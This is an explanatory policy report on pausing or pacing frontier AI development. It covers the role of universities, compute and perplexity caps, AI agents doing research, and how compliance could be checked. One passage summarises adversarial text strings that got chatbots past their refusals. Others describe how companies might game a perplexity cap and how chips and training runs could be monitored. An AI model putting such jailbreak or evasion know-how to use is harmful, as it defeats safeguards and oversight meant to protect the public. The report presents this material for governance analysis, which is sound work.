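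Only the SAFE AI Act and the Sanders and Casar bill deal directly with the speed of development. Schiff's bill applies at release, when the company's own researchers may already have been using the model for months. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, but Amodei fears a far more damaging attack by AI agents well before then.

Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. That improves the chances of a vote. But Trump, who has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, can veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Companies that want a limit before 2029 may need his support as well as Congress's.

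### When does restraint stop being voluntary?

Restraint is voluntary if a company can end it without being punished by anyone with power over it. By that definition, everything American companies promised one another in 2026 was voluntary. A company that abandoned the Accord would embarrass itself and annoy the president, but it would not break any law. OpenAI's thresholds would also be voluntary unless someone gained the power to punish companies for passing them.

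A contract with penalties would be the natural form for a private limit, because companies would sign it voluntarily and then be bound by it. Under current antitrust law, it is also the riskiest form of agreement for them to sign.

Once a law limits AI development, the limit is no longer voluntary for any company it covers, including those that lobbied for it. Such a law can still grow out of voluntary restraint. If Anthropic asks Congress to limit how fast companies develop AI and Congress does so, Anthropic has in a sense chosen to be bound, while a rival that lobbied against the law has not.

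Government pressure can make a pledge less than fully voluntary before any law passes. When a president invites executives to the White House and presents a pledge for them to sign, they may lose contracts or favour if they refuse. Trump did not need to threaten anyone in September, since the Accord required so little of the companies. It would be harder to persuade companies to sign a pledge to slow down, and one that signed under pressure might look for a way out as soon as the pressure eased.

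## How do ties between universities and companies complicate a pause?

Companies can promise to limit only their own research, but some of the methods they use to train models come from universities, with which they share some staff and funding. A pause that covered only companies would let university research continue. Extending it to universities could stop much of the independent work that checks companies' claims about their models.

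### How close the ties are

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, *Science*, 2023) measures how far AI research has shifted towards companies. Companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. Of people finishing AI doctorates at North American universities, 21 per cent went into industry in 2004 and nearly 70 per cent in 2020. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out.

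Companies still build nearly all the important AI models. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 87, companies and universities together produced five, and a university alone produced one. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list doesn't include every notable model. Universities still write most of the papers, producing 68 per cent of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11.5 per cent for companies.

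Stanford HAI reports that 65 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2024, down from a peak of 77 per cent in 2022. The share fell because the number who found academic jobs rose from 79 to 145, while the number hired by companies rose only slightly, from 280 to 288.

Estimates of how often universities and companies write papers together vary with the field and the conferences counted. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that 27.65 per cent of language processing papers from those years had at least one company author, but only 2.68 per cent had company authors alone. About nine in ten papers with a company author therefore also had an author from elsewhere, usually a university. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found a marked increase in joint papers since about 2010,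 with Microsoft's laboratory in Asia and Alibaba as the most frequent company partners. In machine learning, however, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the share of papers involving companies fell to 11.4 per cent in 2020–2024. The fall may mean that companies and universities are working together less, or only that companies are publishing less of their research.

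Company money is easier to trace, because authors usually name their funders in the acknowledgements. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Big technology companies funded 10 per cent of the papers published from 2018 to 2022, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51 per cent. The company share peaked at 11 per cent in 2020 and was 9 per cent in 2022, when the data end. These are minimum figures, since some authors leave out a sponsor.

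Joint appointments are the hardest tie to count, but income gives an indirect measure. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), a study of American researchers' careers, found that second jobs made up a growing share of AI academics' earnings after 2017.

### What moves between them

#### People

Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, joined Meta's superintelligence lab in July 2026. One of Koyejo's doctoral students had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. *Leading US Professors Leave for OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Giants* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, lists several similar moves that year. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical, so he could in principle return. Joey Gonzalez, a professor at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who take such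 leave to stay in industry, because it is hard to give up a company's computers and go back to working with students who have very few.

In July 2026, the Chinese technology site ifanr reported that The Atlantic had counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. Pay is part of the reason. Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1 per cent of company scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001.

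#### Money and compute

In March 2025 OpenAI announced NextGenAI, which promised 15 research institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford, a total of $50 million in grants, compute and access to OpenAI's models. That is about 1% of the estimated $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, but a share of it may determine which experiments a university group can run if the group cannot afford to rent many chips.

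#### Methods

Two methods from Stanford show how university research gets into company training. The first is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and four colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo published in 2022. A language model compares each word of a text with the others, which for N words takes a table of roughly N² numbers. Earlier software wrote the whole table to the chip's large but slow memory and read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks in the chip's fast memory, without ever storing the whole table. It gives the same result, but it trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as a widely used alternative. PyTorch, which most developers use to build their models, added the method the following year. Staff at Nvidia and Meta helped write a later version, and Dao became both a professor at Princeton and chief scientist of the company Together AI.

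The second is direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. It simplifies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the main model to earn high rewards. The Stanford group showed mathematically that the reward model is unnecessary. Let *a* be the number of times more likely the tuned model is to give the preferred answer than the original model was, and *b* the same ratio for the rejected answer. The tuned model then implies that people will choose the preferred answer with probability

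*a*^β / (*a*^β + *b*^β),

where β controls how far the model may move from the original. If β is 1 and tuning has doubled the chance of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the probability is 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 80 per cent. Developers can adjust the model directly until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. Meta used the method for its Llama 3 models in 2024, explaining that it took less compute than the alternatives it had tried and worked better.

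Both inventions made large training runs cheaper, but a limit on such runs would not have affected either one, because neither group needed a frontier model or a data centre.

#### Company models in university research

Universities also depend on companies. Computer scientists had long assumed that two common problems could not be solved much faster than by the obvious methods. One, called 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The other is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. In October 2026, Josh Alman of Columbia and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The time needed grows with the size of the problem to the power 1.9992 instead of 2 for 3SUM, and 2.9995 instead of 3 for shortest routes. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the paper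 that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

The speed-up is far too small to matter in practice, but many other results in the field depend on those assumptions. Academics could not have run the model themselves, because Anthropic had not released it. If a pause required companies to switch off their strongest internal models, it would also end collaborations like this one, giving some scientists who don't build AI a reason to oppose the pause.

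Depending on company models can also make researchers distrust the companies. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denied having seen the unpublished work and said that his prompts could not have influenced its model. Outsiders cannot easily check either account. A university researcher who needs a company's model may have to describe an unfinished idea to a competitor. Academics who use a company's tools to investigate that company would have the same worry.

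### If only one side stops

If the leading companies stopped developing new models for a year while universities carried on, groups like those at Stanford would keep publishing ways to train models more cheaply. When the companies resumed, they could use a year's worth of new methods at once, which would recover some of the lost time. Developers that had not joined the pause could use the methods immediately.

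Researchers might also move to universities during a pause, either on loan from companies with idle staff or by leaving on their own. Akcigit and colleagues found that scientists publish 65 per cent fewer papers a year and file far more patents after moving permanently from universities to companies. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) estimates that moves to top firms keep about 1,000 AI papers a year out of the public domain. Researchers who returned to universities would probably publish more, though their contracts would still forbid them to reveal trade secrets. A pause in companies could therefore make research more open, which would help science in general but also any developer that ignored the pause.

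Stopping universities as well would avoid this problem but lose independent scrutiny. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, found strings of nonsense text that made small open models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots, whose makers had trained them to refuse. The companies could have found the flaw themselves, but they had less reason to publish it. Outside scrutiny is becoming harder, since developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, according to Stanford HAI.

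Universities are not always independent of AI companies. Zico Kolter, one of Zou's co-authors, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 while remaining a professor. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had an author with financial ties to big technology companies. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors in about three months to study AI's effect on jobs, and that some observers worry that corporate backing could distort such work. A tie does not make a finding wrong, and an adviser with inside knowledge of a company may ask better questions. But Amodei's plan for pacing depends on outside evaluators, and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as companies draw professors and students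 away, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern AI.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

Most plans for a slowdown exempt safety research, but reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard safety research can be to separate from capability development. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an influential version of the technique in 2017 to teach AI systems goals that people find hard to write down as a formula. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person which of two short clips looked more like a backflip, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

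In 2022 OpenAI applied the approach to GPT-3, which often ignored what users asked for. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI suggested that the training had brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had, so it may have added few new ones. Still, users could get far more out of the model, and OpenAI used the same approach that year to make ChatGPT, which started the commercial race.

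Christiano later argued that the research had done more good than harm. He thought that others would soon have found ways to make the models useful, and that holding back would have left people underestimating them until a more sudden jump. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the research. Direct preference optimisation is similarly mixed, since it makes models follow people's preferences and also cuts the cost of training them.

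Safety researchers often need access to frontier models too, because smaller ones may not show the failures they want to study. Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined Google DeepMind for the data, compute and budget that safety research requires, ifanr reports. Tiku reports that Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced in July 2026 that he was joining OpenAI's safety division, minutes after he won the top prize in mathematics. A pause on new training runs would leave existing models available for study, but a pause on all post-training would also stop many safety experiments, since researchers often have to change a model to learn whether a safeguard works.

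### A draft treaty that would restrict research

The most detailed proposal to restrict research itself is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The training runs for many models near the frontier in 2025 had already exceeded the higher limit.

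A limit on compute alone would not hold, they argue, because algorithmic progress would steadily weaken it. Eventually ordinary consumer computers could be dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those too. So Article VIII of the draft also restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs;
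- ways to spread training across many sites, or to design it so that it evades the limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. An international office would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that governments monitor it. Countries could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research.

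To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the relevant group is small. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier development, and that attendance at leading AI conferences is about 70,000. The conference figure is more relevant to a rule that covered universities, and it seems to be growing. Stanford HAI counted about 101,000 attendances at 16 conferences in 2025, though some people went to several. Scher and colleagues concede in their draft that a few researchers with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect.

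Other proposals would restrict what people may publish. According to Time magazine, Gladstone AI, a company the US State Department had paid to study the risks, suggested in 2024 that the government urgently consider outlawing publication of the weights of powerful models. The ban on recursive self-improvement that Representative Casar wants would also have to cover some research, depending on its wording.

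### One discovery and four places to draw a line

Suppose a professor works one day a week for an AI company, which funds 40 per cent of the professor's university group. A public agency funds the rest. The group studies reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and wants to make that reasoning easier for people to check. After three days of experiments on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the group discovers a way to train such models with a quarter of the usual compute. Could a pause have prevented this discovery, and should it have?

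A limit based on **compute** does not cover the discovery. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, so the group used about 4 × 10²¹, well below the level at which even monitoring begins. The limit does apply to a company that uses the method in a run above the cap. But a company that stays just under the cap can now train a model that would previously have needed four times as much compute, so the unchanged cap has become less restrictive.

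Suppose instead that the pause applies to **employers**, but only AI companies. The professor has to stop the research on the day spent at the company but may continue it on the other four. Extending the rule to anyone who takes company money would cover the professor's whole group, but also the many safety researchers whom companies support. It would still exempt an identical group with only public funding. Companies could respond by giving universities money with fewer conditions, since they can use whatever the universities publish.

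A rule about **topics** fits the case best, because dramatically cheaper training of general-purpose models is what Article VIII describes. But when the group applied for its grant, the topic was making AI easier to supervise, which almost every supporter of a pause wants to encourage. The work became restricted only when it succeeded. The draft provides secure channels for researchers to report accidental discoveries, but they would have to recognise what they had found and be willing to suppress it.

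Restricting **publication** would let the group finish its work but not share it. That would keep the method from rivals and from developers outside the agreement, as the physicists of 1940 kept their fission results from Germany, but the sponsor would still have it because its part-time employee already knows it. The sponsor would then have an advantage over other developers that publication would have removed, and other scientists could not check whether the method also made the model's reasoning less honest.

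The draft treaty offers a more promising approach to this case, in which inspectors would check that permitted runs above 10²² operations used only approved methods, such as those on a published list. A country could adopt that rule without banning the research. The professor could publish, but companies could not use the method in any monitored run until someone had approved it. The restriction would then apply at the point where a discovery makes large models more powerful, whoever made the discovery. But companies would have to let inspectors see their training code, and unused methods would still accumulate for anyone who later broke the rules.

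### Academic freedom, free speech and vague rules

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and they hope to keep the restrictions narrow. The limits academics already accept, such as ethics reviews of experiments on people and permits for work with dangerous germs, mostly concern what a researcher does to a person or a microbe. But the draft would restrict mathematical ideas and the teaching of them, and it would give officials power over which questions a scholar may ask. A government could use that power for purposes other than safety, such as protecting a favoured company from competition.

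In the United States, such a law would raise First Amendment questions, because the amendment protects most scientific publication as speech. The nearest precedent is nuclear secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works, and a judge temporarily blocked the article. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law is constitutional.

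Encryption is a closer comparison, because it also consists of mathematics and code. The American government long treated strong encryption as a weapon that nobody could export without a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued in 1995. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that his source code was protected speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any final ruling. The case suggests that a ban on publishing training methods would spend years in court, perhaps longer than the pause it was meant to support. Governments can refuse grants much more freely, as the American restrictions on virus research showed, but that would not stop privately funded groups.

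Vague wording makes both problems worse. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down New York rules meant to keep subversive teachers out of state universities, partly because teachers could not tell what the rules forbade and would avoid anything doubtful. Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence. FlashAttention made one kind of training up to three times as fast. People could disagree about whether that is a dramatic reduction in compute, and nobody in 2022 knew how widely developers would use the method. Under the draft, an office would interpret the categories and answer researchers' questions. Its rulings would make the rule clearer over time, but researchers would come to need permission for work they can now start without asking.

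### Could a pause leave universities alone?

If companies do nearly all the frontier work, a pause might be able to exempt universities without losing much of its effect, and so avoid most of the legal trouble. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) describes academia as having lost its role as the driving force in AI technology. Only one of 95 models came from a university, which seems to confirm this.

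Universities contribute methods, though, so the number of models is the wrong measure of their role. According to Stanford HAI, universities produced more of the 100 most-cited AI papers than any other sector in every year from 2021 to 2024, while the number from companies alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. This does not prove that academic ideas now drive progress, because companies became more secretive over the same period and may no longer publish their best methods.

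How much an exemption for universities would weaken a pause depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year. If universities account for a share *s* of that progress and continue alone for *T* years, they reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3^(*sT*). Nobody knows *s*, so the table gives results for two possible values.

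| Universities' share of progress in methods | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.1 times less compute | 1.2 times | 3 times |
| 30 per cent | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 27 times |

An exemption would weaken a pause of the year or two that Amodei has in mind only slightly at the lower share, but noticeably at the higher one. It could make any fixed limit on compute useless over the decades that the draft treaty might last. The real figures might be lower, because a method that works on a small model often fails on a large one, and no company could test it at full scale during a pause. They might be higher, because university groups can use the AI models already on sale to speed up their own research.

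For a short pause, exempting universities therefore looks better than restricting them, as long as the exemption has its own compute ceiling. Without one, a company could pay for a data centre on a campus and continue its research there. Company-funded work below the ceiling is harder to deal with. A government could exempt it on the condition that the research group published its results when it gave them to the sponsor, so that the company gained no private advantage. The condition would keep the research open to scrutiny, but it would also give the results to developers that had refused to pause.

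## What would have to be limited, and could anyone check?

A compute ceiling on university research would help only if researchers could not achieve much below it and someone could tell when they had exceeded it. Limits on companies face the same two difficulties. Compute is the easiest part of AI development to measure, but models also improve through better training methods, and AI systems now do part of the work of finding them.

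### Effective compute

The physical compute in a training run is the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform. Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets out of each operation, compared with the methods of some earlier date. The product of the two is effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

If a new training run uses ten times as many operations as an old one, and its methods need only a fifth as many for the same result, its effective compute is 50 times as large. Epoch AI estimates the contribution of better methods indirectly, by attributing to them the gains in models' capabilities that training compute doesn't account for.

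Suppose that physical compute grows fourfold each year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, and a 100-fold gain takes

ln 100 / ln 12 ≈ 1.9 years.

If an agreement freezes physical compute while research on methods continues as before, the same gain takes

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

The freeze cuts the speed of progress by more than half but does not stop it.

Both inputs come from the years before AI did much research. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. The usual source for efficiency is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which compared more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute required for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. The central estimate is equivalent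 to a gain of slightly less than threefold a year. A 100-fold gain is 6.6 halvings, so with compute frozen it would take 2.8 years at the fast end of the range and 7.8 years at the slow end.

Progress has sped up since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. An index score cannot directly replace either number in the calculation, but 4.2 years may well be too long for 2026.

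A freeze on compute might also slow the improvement of methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho's estimates imply for 2012 to 2023. The main innovations, tested on small models, explained less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. So part of the apparent improvement in methods occurs only because developers keep using more compute, and that part would stop in a freeze.

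This is only moderately encouraging for anyone who favours a compute cap. Developers would keep the advantages of scale they already have, and most of the effect comes from one design change, which is weak evidence about the effect of the next one.

### When AI does the research

*When AI builds itself* described how much code Claude was writing at Anthropic by the middle of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) has since given figures for whole research tasks. It estimated that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of the tasks in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training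 runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

Researchers have also handed more work to AI. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that in mid-August, agents in its research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day in August, at list prices, and $2,400 a day by the time of the November report.

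These numbers weaken the case for a cap that covers only training runs, because existing models could still be used to look for better methods. If agents doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. A 100-fold gain would then take 2.1 years even with physical compute frozen, only slightly longer than the 1.9 years before the freeze.

OpenAI's figures do not establish that this has happened. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and an agent can finish a task without discovering anything. In the first half of the year, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. People still chose what to work on, and agents still had to wait for chips to run their experiments. A limit on compute for experiments as well as training would therefore slow agents much as it would slow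 people.

#### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

In August 2026 OpenAI provided some accidental evidence about limits that cover only part of a company's research. In the week after it restricted its Astra model to more secure systems, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The number used for other classes of model rose by 17.2 per cent, and because those classes had been using many more chips, the rise offset about 85 per cent of the fall. Those percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

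By OpenAI's account, nobody there was trying to get round the rule. Researchers had chips and found something useful to do with them. A limit on one kind of model or training will probably have a similar effect unless it comes with a limit on total research compute, like the one Lifland favours. One week at one company is thin evidence, but hardly anyone else has published data on the question.

### Four ways to set the limit

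To agree on a limit, developers need a quantity that they can all measure and that rises with the danger. The main candidates are training compute, test scores, waiting periods and perplexity.

| Yardstick | When a developer knows the result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run starts | Better methods |
| Test scores | During or after training | Abilities that the tests miss |
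| Waiting period | In advance, from the calendar | How much better the new model is |
| Perplexity | Roughly, before the run starts | Gains from reinforcement learning and later steps |

**Training compute** is easy to calculate. A common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. But a fixed cap on compute would allow more capable models as methods improve.

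*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicted that if progress no longer came mainly from larger pre-training runs, regulators would lose the one point where they could reliably observe it, and oversight would become more diffuse.

**Test scores** come closer to what people care about, such as whether a model can break into a computer network. Epoch AI's index can compare models that took different tests, because it assigns each test a difficulty and each model a capability, using the values that best fit all the results together. But a developer learns a model's score only once the model exists. Tests also become useless when models get nearly everything right. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A limit on recursive self-improvement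 would most need to track those abilities.

Waiting periods, like Anthropic's 14 days, need no measure of capability beyond a rule for which models count as new. The delay is the same after a small improvement as after a huge one.

### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity. Eight days later, OpenAI built its offer of shared thresholds around the idea.

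When a language model reads a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the tokens that really came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ for a text of *n* tokens, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as if it had given four tokens equal probability at each step. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

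Perplexity also measures how far the model could compress the text. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, one with 1/4 takes two, and one with 1/8 takes three. These three tokens take six bits, an average of two each, so the perplexity is 2² = 4.

Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they also call the pre-training loss and which is about 1.39 in the example. They measure it on text the model has not seen, before post-training begins.

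#### OpenAI's case

Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict or compress a very large body of data. If so, how well a model predicts is the best single sign of how far AI has come. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that this measure has held up remarkably well while many tests have become obsolete. Unlike training compute, it also reflects better pre-training methods, which lower perplexity just as more chips do.

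OpenAI published its own figures as a first step, although doing so showed competitors where it stood. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

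*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a trend to the 13 models in OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.68 would take more than three and a half years at the older rate, but about six months at the newer one. If the trend is real, a cap at 0.76 would block a step that OpenAI could otherwise take in 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change may come from the way OpenAI measured. All the figures are for a small set of OpenAI's own code, and recent models have trained more heavily on code.

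According to the summary in Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Pachocki admits four problems: scores are hard to compare between companies, nobody can tell from a score which dangerous things a model can do, the measure misses progress outside pre-training, and no one knows how low perplexity can go.

The problem of comparing scores between companies looks solvable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the score, but researchers can correct for that. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble one set of texts for everyone to use.

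#### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) answered for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a cap on loss would give companies a reason to get more out of that stage instead. They could also look for better ways to train models while the cap was in place.

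Pre-training loss can miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's index, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The index usually rises 16.6 points a year, so a 22-point gap is about 16 months of progress. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar perplexities, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If the industry had capped perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025.

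Ivanov's newer paper, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the progress would have continued under a cap, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. The result was nearly the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or on web pages, which somewhat weakens the complaint about OpenAI's data.

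Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and warns that the result may not carry over to closed models. The effect could easily be smaller, because companies would move staff and chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's researchers moved chips away from Astra, and the remaining 52 per cent of progress would grow. The shift that worries Kaplan also raises safety concerns, since reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own.

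Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could also game the measure by producing a score that understates its model's ability. They propose having technical auditors read the training algorithms and data, and give models extra training to bring out any hidden ability. They expect auditors to notice crude attempts. Cases would be harder to judge when a company changed its training for ordinary technical reasons and the score shifted as a side effect.

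Larsen and colleagues still want companies to adopt the cap, provided an independent third party enforces it. They argue that a rule that misses progress outside pre-training is incomplete but not harmful, and that developers could add limits on other kinds of training later. This seems right as long as people are still willing to accept a second rule after the first. But they also think it plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough for companies to produce a superhuman AI researcher by post-training alone. If so, a perplexity cap by itself comes too late to prevent that.

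### Counting chips and data centres

Whatever measure a limit uses, companies will want proof that their competitors are keeping to it. Inspectors could start with chips, because only a few firms make the advanced ones and large numbers of them are hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws around 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and shows up in satellite images, planning applications and power contracts. Inspectors could use sales records and site visits to estimate how many chips a company has, and therefore the largest training run it could complete in a given time. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, but in practice they would take about a month.

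Inspectors cannot tell from an inventory of chips whether the chips are serving customers or training a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. A developer would later give inspectors a record of its training runs, and they would check the snapshots against it. This would require new software on the chips, secure storage and considerable trust between them and the companies, but inspectors could confirm how much training had taken place without the model being made public.

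Small experiments would remain the hardest to check. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts monitoring at 10²² operations, which a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform in under two minutes. Inspectors could watch for runs lasting weeks, but they could not feasibly check every job of that size, and much of the work on new methods consists of such jobs. They could more realistically check the total compute a company uses for research than its individual experiments.

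### Reports and whistleblowers

Companies already have to report some of this. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. OpenAI says the law should also require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and that it will keep publishing its own figures regardless.

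Company reports to regulators work well for things that have a date and a number, such as large training runs. They work less well for better methods, because a method may begin as a remark in a meeting, and its discoverer may not know for months how much compute it saves. Regulators also depend on companies to count honestly, so a report is most useful when someone can compare it with another source, such as electricity bills.

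Employees would be the people most likely to expose a secret project, because they know about plans and methods that no meter can record. SB 53 protects those who report catastrophic risks. But many employees own shares in their employer and may not want to damage it. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. A whistleblower also needs a clear rule to point to. An engineer can easily recognise a forbidden training run, but will hesitate to report colleagues under a rule against research that might "materially advance" AI.

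When agents do three days' work for every day that a person works, fewer employees witness each experiment. But agents leave written records of nearly everything they do. An inspector with access to those records could search them, which isn't possible with spoken conversations.

### Evaluators inside the companies

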